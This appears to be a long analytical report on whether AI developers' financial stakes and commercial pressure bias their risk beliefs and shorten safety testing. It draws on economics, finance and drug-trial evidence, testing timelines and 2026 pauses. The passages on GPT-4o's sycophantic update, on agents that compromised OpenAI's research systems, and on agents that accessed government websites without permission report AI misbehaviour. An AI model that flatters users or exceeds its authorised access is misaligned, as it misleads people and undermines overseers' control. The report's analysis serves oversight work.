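Denial tends to fade when other people's optimism does some good. Bénabou's example is a bank that issues ordinary mortgages, which stay profitable in a mild recession. An employee benefits when her colleagues work too hard on a disappointing but harmless product, so she finds the bad news easier to accept. Very bad news can also end denial. If the flawed project lost each worker 40 points, a quarter of them through her own work, denial would lose her 11 points and give her only 10.5 points of comfort, even if all her colleagues were in denial. But if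 people's fates depend closely enough on each other, worse news can instead push a realistic group into denial.

Bénabou expects the most denial in companies with new and complex technology that is usually profitable but occasionally disastrous, and among people who can't easily leave because their savings, skills or reputations depend on the company. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held an average of 58 percent of their pension portfolios in its stock. They could have sold at almost any time, but most never did. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns owned 30 percent of its stock until the last day.

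AI developers fit this description well. But an AI catastrophe would also hurt people who own no shares, and hardly any of them could prevent it alone. In the model, people in that position lose little by denying the risk. Professors and members of the public therefore have a motive to deny it too, and owning shares would add to that motive.

The model also implies that employees take their beliefs from their leaders, because a leader's mistakes hurt employees more than employees' mistakes hurt the leader. A chief executive who takes catastrophe seriously should therefore make employees more realistic. This is all theory, and Bénabou noted that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole company or market.

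### What mortgage traders did with their own money

Before the 2008 financial crisis, Wall Street firms bought home loans, bundled them and sold shares of the bundles to investors, a business called securitization. When house prices collapsed, many people concluded that the firms' staff had seen the crash coming and kept selling for the bonuses. That would make bad incentives the problem, but false belief was at least part of it if the staff themselves had believed in the housing market.

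*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) looked at the homes Wall Street staff bought for themselves to test whether they believed the mortgages they sold were sound. Their sales pitches couldn't show this, because a dishonest trader and a deluded one would tell customers the same thing. But a trader who knowingly sells bad mortgages for a bonus has no reason to spend the bonus on an overpriced house.

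The researchers took 400 mid-level securitization managers from the attendance list of an early 2006 industry conference and used public records to trace every home the managers owned from 2000 to 2010. They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't specialize in real estate. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned good money in the boom, but had less reason to know about mortgages. The lawyers matched the managers in age and location.

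If managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying more. The managers were no more likely to sell than the analysts or lawyers. In 2005, they bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of 12.1 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. The gap between managers and analysts is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between managers and lawyers could be.

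The managers also lost by trading. Cheng and colleagues estimated the return on each person's homes and cash from 2000 to 2010, and the managers' return was 4.5 percentage points below the analysts'. About 2.7 points of that gap came from when and where they bought and sold. Managers who sold mortgage securities did worse than managers who bought them, although critics most suspected the sellers of knowing the truth.

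The study is good evidence that these managers did not generally foresee a housing crash. But the researchers couldn't see whether anyone had bet against housing in other ways, and the managers' own homes are weak evidence of what they thought of loans to poor borrowers. The study also can't show why the managers were wrong. Their jobs may have made them optimistic, or people already optimistic about housing may have chosen those jobs. A disinterested person with the same information might have missed the bubble too.

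The main lesson for AI is that well-paid insiders with excellent information can be sincerely wrong about a danger in their own industry. Inferring beliefs from personal finances is harder with AI, though. Someone who expects a housing crash can save money by renting, but selling shares wouldn't help someone who expects human extinction, because the cash would become worthless too. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 25 percent might sensibly keep every share, since the shares could be worth a fortune in the other 75 percent of cases. Her retirement savings wouldn't reveal much either, because people who expect doom and people who expect AI to make everybody rich both have little reason to save.

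Private behavior might still reveal what employees believe about smaller risks. For example, researchers could check whether the people who sell an AI agent as safe for banks let it handle their own bank accounts.

### What happens when drug companies pay for the research

Drug companies often pay for trials of their own products, so medicine has the largest body of evidence on research by people with a stake in the results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined papers that compared company-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices with other trials. Company-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked. At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent trials found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored trials would. Company-sponsored trials were also 1.34 times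 as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions.

The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms, the outcome closest to AI safety. The ratio for harms was 1.37, with a plausible range of 0.64 to 2.93, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether sponsorship makes products look safer than they are.

Company trials were no worse on most standard measures of quality, and they were better at keeping participants and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. This might be motivated reasoning by researchers who wanted the drug to work, but there are other explanations.

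Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, argues that drug companies and their contractors design the trials, analyze the data and draft the papers themselves, so they mostly don't need to influence independent researchers. They can choose a weak competitor or a convenient dose for the comparison, and publish favorable results more often than unfavorable ones. A company can pursue its interests this way without anyone involved believing anything false.

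Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded by Wyeth alone, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs she studied, a drug looked 49 percent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

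Most of that effect came from companies leaving unfavorable trials unpublished. Oostrom also found that companies test better drugs and choose weaker competitors, which inflates simpler comparisons like those in the Cochrane review. The sponsorship effect shrank after 2005, when medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to hide a failure.

An AI developer could mislead the public about its models by publishing only the tests with reassuring results, even if every researcher on its staff reported honestly. Its staff would still know the truth, but investors and customers might not. A rule requiring the developer to announce its tests in advance could help without changing what its staff believe.

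Drug research is a poor guide to how far beliefs can drift, though. A trial has a comparison group and a standard measure of success, so even a hopeful researcher has to compare their expectations with a measured result. No similar test exists for the chance that people lose control of AI within 20 years. Two people can look at the same evidence and defend estimates of 1 percent and 30 percent, which leaves much more room for wishful thinking.

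### Do estimates differ by employer?

If owning shares made people complacent about AI risk, researchers at AI developers should worry less than researchers elsewhere. The few surveys that compare the two groups don't clearly show this.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 percent of those he contacted. They rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

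| Statement | Industry | Academia | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |

In Field's survey, industry staff were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but slightly less likely to call safety work a waste of time. Fewer than 20 industry staff answered, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The industry group included engineers at any company that uses AI, and Field didn't ask who owned shares.

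The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much larger, probably in large part because people who worry about AI are more likely to choose that career. Most of the safety researchers in the survey had also taken part in the same fellowship. Safety researchers have a stake of their own, because their jobs depend on other people taking the danger seriously.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at leading developers, four who used to work at one and nine in academia. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those who showed little concern were mostly academics, who were also more skeptical that AI could rapidly improve itself. Staff at the developers said their leaders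 encouraged them to discuss such dangers, as Bénabou's model would predict if the leaders are realists.

The participants offered several reasons for the divide. One was that staff at developers had watched models improve first-hand and seen earlier objections fail. Some participants said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the developers, which is a selection effect. Skeptics pointed out that developers depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate what AI can do. Academics have incentives too. One researcher said that people in universities avoid the subject for fear of losing funding, and another said that raising it can make a person look like a crackpot.

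A financial stake could raise or lower a person's estimate of AI risk. Believing that AGI is near makes a developer's shares look valuable, but it also makes catastrophe look nearer. Suppose an academic sees a 20 percent chance of AGI within ten years and a 25 percent chance that it would end in disaster, for an overall risk of 5 percent. An employee of a developer might put those chances at 80 percent and 10 percent, for an overall risk of 8 percent. He would look more worried in a survey that measured only overall risk, although he thinks AGI is much less likely to end in disaster. Researchers should ask for the two estimates separately, and should ask about the employee's own company as well as AI in general.

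Selection alone can produce far larger differences than any of these. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent among the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, before it began. The two questions were worded slightly differently and AI had advanced in between, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

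### Employees who hold, sell or give up shares

Many employees of AI developers have a lot of money at stake. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's current and former employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a company valuation of $500 billion. An employee who has sold most of her shares has less financial reason to want good news about the company, so researchers could use sales like this one to study whether employees' beliefs about risk change when their financial stake does.

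No study seems to have used that opportunity, or to have isolated the effect of owning shares on beliefs about AI risk in any other way. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group that may already be suitable, 339 experts in industry, academia and elsewhere who give monthly forecasts. In one round, described in LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the organizers asked them to estimate the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's people. If the organizers also asked members about their shares, they could track each person's stake alongside their estimate.

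Such a study would still have to account for employees choosing when to sell, since someone might sell because she has become more worried about the company. Dates that the company set years earlier, such as when an employee first gets full ownership of an award, would give cleaner evidence. Even then, an employee's formal stake may differ from what she cares about. An Anthropic employee who donates shares to charity no longer profits from them, but she may want the price to rise even more than before, because it determines how much her cause receives.

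Some people have been willing to give up a great deal of money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly, and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. He told The New York Times that he had been prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 percent. (OpenAI later said that it would not take back former employees' shares.)

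Kokotajlo had worried about AI for years before he joined OpenAI, and he evidently stayed worried despite his financial stake. But resignations can't show how common this is. A colleague who arrived equally worried and gradually became less so as her shares rose would have had no reason to resign or talk to a newspaper. When worried employees leave, the remaining staff are also less worried on average, even if nobody has changed their mind.

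### Leaders with large stakes who say the risk is high

Few people have more to gain from AI than Dario Amodei, a founder of Anthropic. Yet he has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to the Fortune article *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people within the company share the concern about existential risk.

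His range is close to the estimates of prominent scientists who do not run AI companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton and 20 percent for Yoshua Bengio, though it warns that people mean different things by "doom". Hinton and Bengio also co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. So people with and without large financial stakes can at least agree that the question deserves serious attention.

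Amodei's estimate also hasn't fallen as he has grown richer. He gave the range of 10 to 25 percent in a 2023 podcast interview, when investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion. In September 2025, when they valued it at $183 billion, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. This is one person's public record, and much new evidence about AI came out between the two estimates. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a growing stake makes people deny the danger. A weaker effect remains possible, since without a stake he might have given a higher estimate, such as 40 percent.

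### "Better us than them"

A financial stake might change what a person thinks her own company does about the danger of AI without changing her estimate of that danger. Many people who build AI while calling it dangerous say that if they didn't build it, others would, less carefully. Altman made a version of this argument to Musk in 2015, before OpenAI existed.

An executive who wants to keep her job, her shares and her good opinion of herself has more reason to misjudge how her company affects the risk of catastrophe than to misjudge the overall risk. Suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent with her company among the leaders and 25 percent without it. She can be frightened of AI and still believe that every dollar she raises makes the world safer. If the chance without her company were really 18 percent, the company would be adding to the danger. Nobody can check her estimate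 of that chance, and interviewers rarely ask for it, yet an error of 7 points would make a company that increases the risk appear to reduce it.

A company's belief that it makes the world safer by staying in the race can also be true. Developers differ in how careful they are, and a careful one might invent a safety method that the rest adopt. But the belief needs evidence, because an extra developer is an extra source of danger. In Gan's model of three equally careful companies, the chance of catastrophe falls when one of them nearly stops. Staying in the race helps only if the company takes the place of a more reckless one or makes its rivals more careful.

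Researchers could test whether a financial stake changes beliefs about risk by asking employees of every leading developer which company they would trust most with AGI. If a majority at each of five companies named their own, at most one of those majorities could be right. That would not prove that owning shares had biased them, because people prefer to work for companies they already trust. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people the same question before they apply for a job, after they accept it and again after they leave. It would also help to ask people who turned down an offer.

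Another test would have employees grade several developers' safety policies with the names and other identifying details removed, then grade them again with the names restored. An employee who chose her company for its policies should prefer them in both rounds. If she prefers them only when she knows whose they are, something other than the policies is affecting her judgment, though it might be loyalty rather than money.

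An experiment like Mayraz's could isolate the effect of a financial stake. Researchers would give each participant a bonus tied to the share price of one randomly chosen developer, then pay for accurate forecasts of which developers will report the most serious safety incidents over the next year. If people predicted fewer incidents for the company their bonus depended on, the stake would be the only explanation. A bonus of a few hundred dollars can't match the influence of a fortune in shares, so finding no effect would prove little. But the experiment would be cheap, and some participants could be AI researchers.

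## Has commercial pressure reduced safety testing and research on harms?

Developers' actions on risk are easier to observe than their employees' private beliefs. Developers publish some of their models' testing and release dates, and former staff sometimes tell reporters what happened in between. Much of this evidence concerns OpenAI, where an unusual number of people have talked, so it is a poor guide to whether OpenAI is less careful than its rivals.

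### From six months to a few days

OpenAI's testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models. Eight people familiar with the tests told the newspaper that the work had become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary. One current tester called the change "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be growing more cautious, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

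The newspaper's sources blamed competition, saying that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Haste could be dangerous because some problems take a long time to find. Windows Central reported that, according to a person familiar with GPT-4's tests, dangerous capabilities turned up two months into testing.

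The sources also complained about which models OpenAI tested. A developer can estimate how much harm a model could do in the wrong hands by giving a copy extra training in a dangerous subject, such as virology, and measuring how much it improves. OpenAI had committed to such tests but had reportedly run them only on older, weaker models. A former employee also objected that the company tested unfinished versions of a model, called checkpoints, and then released a slightly different version.

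OpenAI responded that automated tests had made the work faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models and no common standard required the extra training.

GPT-4 is an unusual baseline for comparing testing times. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT launched, when the company had few customers and no close rival. That fits the theory that commercial pressure later shortened the tests. But OpenAI also had few automated tests in 2022, and it now releases new versions every month or two. Many are modest changes to a model it has already tested, so testing every version for six months would make little sense.

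### How long outsiders get

Outside testers' access is easier to track, because developers and testers often publish the dates. A blogger, miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, had an AI model collect them and spot-checked the results. Among the testers are METR, SecureBio and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body:

| Model | Released | Tester | Time |
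|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various experts | About two and a half months before launch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks by METR's account |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
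| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures don't show a steady decline. METR had longer access to GPT-5 than to GPT-4.5, although competition hadn't eased in the six months between them. METR also had at least two weeks with o3, one of the models in the Financial Times story. That story and METR's account could both be right if other testers had less time. The table includes only cases in which somebody disclosed the length of access, and those may not be typical.

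Most of these periods are shorter than the minimum of 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most tests of severe risks. Only GPT-5 came close to that standard. METR received a first version exactly four weeks before the release, though it finished its evaluation in three weeks.

A short schedule may have deprived the public of a safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behavior, received a first version on January 24, 2026, 12 days before the launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Anthropic released the model on schedule. The company markets itself as more careful than its competitors, so this is some evidence that OpenAI isn't the only developer that gives outside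 testers little time.

Testers also need enough access to a model and the freedom to report what they find. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had access to the model's raw written reasoning and to a version that OpenAI called "railfree". But it also signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several developers, METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Customers and investors need those comparisons to judge which developer is most careful, but a tester who publishes them may find it harder to get access next time.

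Access has improved since then. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training as well as before launch, but it named no partners and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). In November it named four partners: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site workspace, a process for settling disputes and rules on conflicts of interest. Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. These evaluators could see how a company decides when to stop testing, which outsiders have mostly had to learn from leaks.

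### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Developers usually describe a model's risks and the tests they ran in a system card or model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Before publishing the card, Google told the news site TechCrunch that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world, but it didn't publish a model card until August.

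A company that publishes no report may still have run the tests, but customers can't check. Google pays for its own AI research, so its case suggests that dependence on outside investors isn't the main cause of such delays. Competition for users could explain them even without pressure from investors.

### GPT-4o: the launch and the flattery

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Staff received invitations to the launch party before the safety team ran its tests, according to reports that Windows Central summarized. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. OpenAI told The Washington Post, which first reported the story, that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

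OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o shows that outside experts had been testing early versions since March. So the complaint is best understood as being about the final checks, which are the easiest to shorten when the launch date is fixed because they come last. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide made a stronger claim when they sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that the company had moved the launch forward to beat Google and had compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death.

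The best-documented case came a year later, and the main source is OpenAI itself. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, encouraged impulsive decisions and fueled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the update and why it released the model despite a warning.

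OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 4 points and the flattering one 9. If only the main signal counts, training favors the honest answer. If users' ratings make up 30 percent of the score, the honest answer gets 6.8 and the flattering one 6.9, so training pushes the model toward flattery even if nobody wants a flattering model.

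The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for models discourage the behavior and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later wrote was the wrong decision.

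Commercial pressure might have been the cause, since a company that wants to grow has good reason to watch what users like. But OpenAI's account mentions no rival, revenue target or deadline, and a charity that ran a chatbot could make the same mistake by asking people whether they enjoyed it. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which describes an error about time more than about money. Users who liked the update were judging how an answer felt that day, and the harm would come later, if they acted on bad advice or came to depend on a machine that always agreed with them.

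Market pressure, or at least public embarrassment, also led OpenAI to correct the mistake quickly. By Sunday, two days after the release, the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. It then promised that problems such as deception and unreliability could block a launch, even when user tests look good. The fault might have lasted much longer if it had been subtler and users had enjoyed it instead of mocking it online.

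### The promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, it disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 members. Six people familiar with the team's work said that it never received anything close to the promised compute and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

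According to one of these people, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI would not yet have broken its promise when it closed the team. The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's capacity later grew tenfold, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be 2 percent of the new total.

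Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources supported his account that the team struggled to get compute. They said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If most of the sources are right, office politics may partly explain the shortage, since the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about chips.

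OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had publicly replied to Leike that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They favored rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. That choice is defensible, but it also moves money from research that no customer pays for to research that helps release the next product.

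Many other safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024. Fortune (2024) named eight besides Leike and Sutskever, including John Schulman, one of the company's founders. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, a rival developer.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to the compute costs of the work it monitors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that work used 30 percent of the company's compute, the monitoring would use another 6 percent. This does not fulfill the earlier 20 percent promise, because the added cost applies only to monitored work and covers monitoring of current models rather than research on future ones. Still, it is a large recurring expense that customers did not ask for.

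Developers publish their revenue far more readily than how many people work on safety or how many chips those people use. Without several years of these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether safety's share of the budget has grown or shrunk. The share could easily have shrunk even if the safety staff doubled, because everything else at these companies has grown so fast.

### Models held back

Developers have held back models that could bring in money several times in 2026, so commercial pressure does not always determine whether they release a model.

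In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave the model to selected organizations that could use it to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. The company gave up sales, though perhaps fewer than it seems, because a developer that is short of chips can't serve everybody anyway. News of a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity.

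The US government initiated some restricted releases. It asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model, and it had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused training in August after its own agents had compromised its research systems, and that it also moved resources toward safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for the pause, early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the highest level of danger in the company's own rules on cyberattacks. Constantin noted that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, saw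 no need to pause at the time.

In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. A week later, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

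That delay may have cost OpenAI money. Its annualized revenue barely changed over the next two months, though the weak reception of its next model could also explain that. It is also hard to tell how much of the caution was voluntary. OpenAI announced the delay one day before AI executives were due to meet the president, while the whole industry was under pressure over how people might abuse its models.

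Anthropic's latest delay looks the least like a reaction to an accident. On November 30, 11 days after the company's public offering, Amodei disclosed that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said that the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better control over its behavior, and that no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve future ones.

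Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If so, six weeks is a long delay, enough to halve a three-month lead. Anthropic would lose little at first, because it could keep selling its current models and use the chips for customers or safety research in the meantime. The loss would come later, when its next model was released late.

A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company was playing down its willingness to pay for safety and would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. The delay suggests that it will accept at least a small cost even if other companies don't. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the steps go in the right direction but are far too small, because he thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development.

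Competition for staff may also have encouraged caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He wrote that other companies almost always became more interested in the practice after a few such messages. This is one executive's account of his own success, but researchers could test it by checking whether rivals adopt a practice soon after losing candidates over it. Amodei, who had just sold $81 billion of shares, also called a commercial race to the bottom "very real" in the essay.

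### Did commercial pressure cause the cuts?

No two AI developers differ only in how much commercial pressure they face, so it is hard to tell whether that pressure shortens safety tests. Developers with more money also have different staff, products and beliefs. Comparing OpenAI across years has the same problem, because its models, methods and customers changed along with its finances.

Leaks aren't a fair sample of what happens inside a company either. Employees are more likely to call a reporter about a safety test that was cut short than about one that was extended. But leaks can also leave out the worst cases. In 2024, Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity partly because they feared losing their shares under OpenAI's exit agreements, and the same fear may have kept some people with worse stories quiet.

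The length of a test is hard to interpret because better tools have made some testing faster. Putting 10,000 dangerous questions to a model once took a team weeks, but might take an afternoon when software asks the questions and grades the answers. Experts still need time to think when they look for unknown ways to misuse a model, and teams still need time to fix the problems found in testing.

It would therefore be more useful to know which planned tests testers didn't finish. If a developer listed its tests before setting a launch date and later marked the ones it dropped, outsiders could tell faster testing from weaker testing. Embedded evaluators could also record whether the list gets shorter in the weeks after a rival releases a model or before a funding deadline. Such a pattern across many launches would be much stronger evidence of commercial pressure than another anonymous complaint.

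People who took part in OpenAI's tests say that competition shortened them, and OpenAI admits that it released at least one model because users liked it, despite its experts' doubts. Commercial pressure has therefore likely had some effect, but the size of that effect is unknown, and the delays of 2026 show that it has limits.

### Which harms do companies study?

Companies also decide which dangers their researchers work on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A language model picked out 1,178 papers about safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. Each institution got credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

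The companies' safety work focused on alignment, meaning training a model to behave as intended, and on testing, mostly before release. University researchers focused more on bias and ethics. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and harms, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "addictive", and only 4 percent of the companies' papers matched.

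The figure for universities was only 6 percent, so the neglect is hardly unique to companies. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16 percent against 12. Their choice of subjects is more revealing than the totals. These shares follow from the study's counts:

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 1.6% (24 papers) | 0.8% (28) |
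| Flattery, persuasion and similar behavior | 0.4% (6) | 0.4% (16) |
| Finance | 0.6% (9) | 1.0% (36) |
| Medicine | 0.6% (9) | 1.5% (53) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 0.5% (8) | 1.5% (53) |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their research as universities did to models that make things up or write faulty code, problems that annoy paying customers. They devoted only a third as large a share as universities did to misinformation, which mostly harms other people. This fits the idea that companies study the harms that cost them money, though the numbers are small and a keyword search misses papers that use different terms.

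Published papers are also an incomplete record of what companies know. A developer may keep its research on a harm private because the findings could help a rival or a plaintiff. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o a month after the study's data end. It was already researching emotional reliance at the time but had not yet made that work part of its launch checks.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harms, but their data can't separate the effects of the two. Some founders of these companies worried about catastrophe before they had anything to sell, so they might have favored alignment research even without investors. But alignment research also makes money, because the training that keeps a model under control also makes it follow a customer's instructions.

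Companies therefore don't simply neglect present harms in favor of distant ones, or the reverse. The superalignment team worked on the most distant danger and couldn't get enough chips, while companies give plenty of attention to chatbots that invent facts today. How neglected a danger is also depends on how much attention it deserves. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent could think that research on it is badly underfunded even if it makes up most of the published work.

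The clearest gap in the published research is on medium-term harms. Strauss and colleagues found no paper, from companies or universities, on people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them. Such harms develop too slowly to show up in a company's brief trial of an update on a few users, and they are too ordinary to be covered by tests designed to prevent a catastrophe. Studying them requires following the same people for months, and the companies hold most of the records researchers would need.

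## Do companies keep safety promises that become expensive?

OpenAI never made clear how much compute it had promised its superalignment team, so outsiders still can't tell whether it broke the promise. Developers have made more precise promises in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that explain how they test for severe risks and what they will do about them. The most demanding promises cost nothing at first, because they applied only to models that nobody could build yet.

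### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who later led a major rewrite of the policy, had worked out the basic idea with METR. He recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. If a company had publicly said a model was unsafe to train without a certain protection, it would have to build that protection or stop.

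Anthropic's policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Each threshold required safeguards, including filters on the model's answers and protection against theft. If a model was about to reach a threshold and the safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause development and release until they were.

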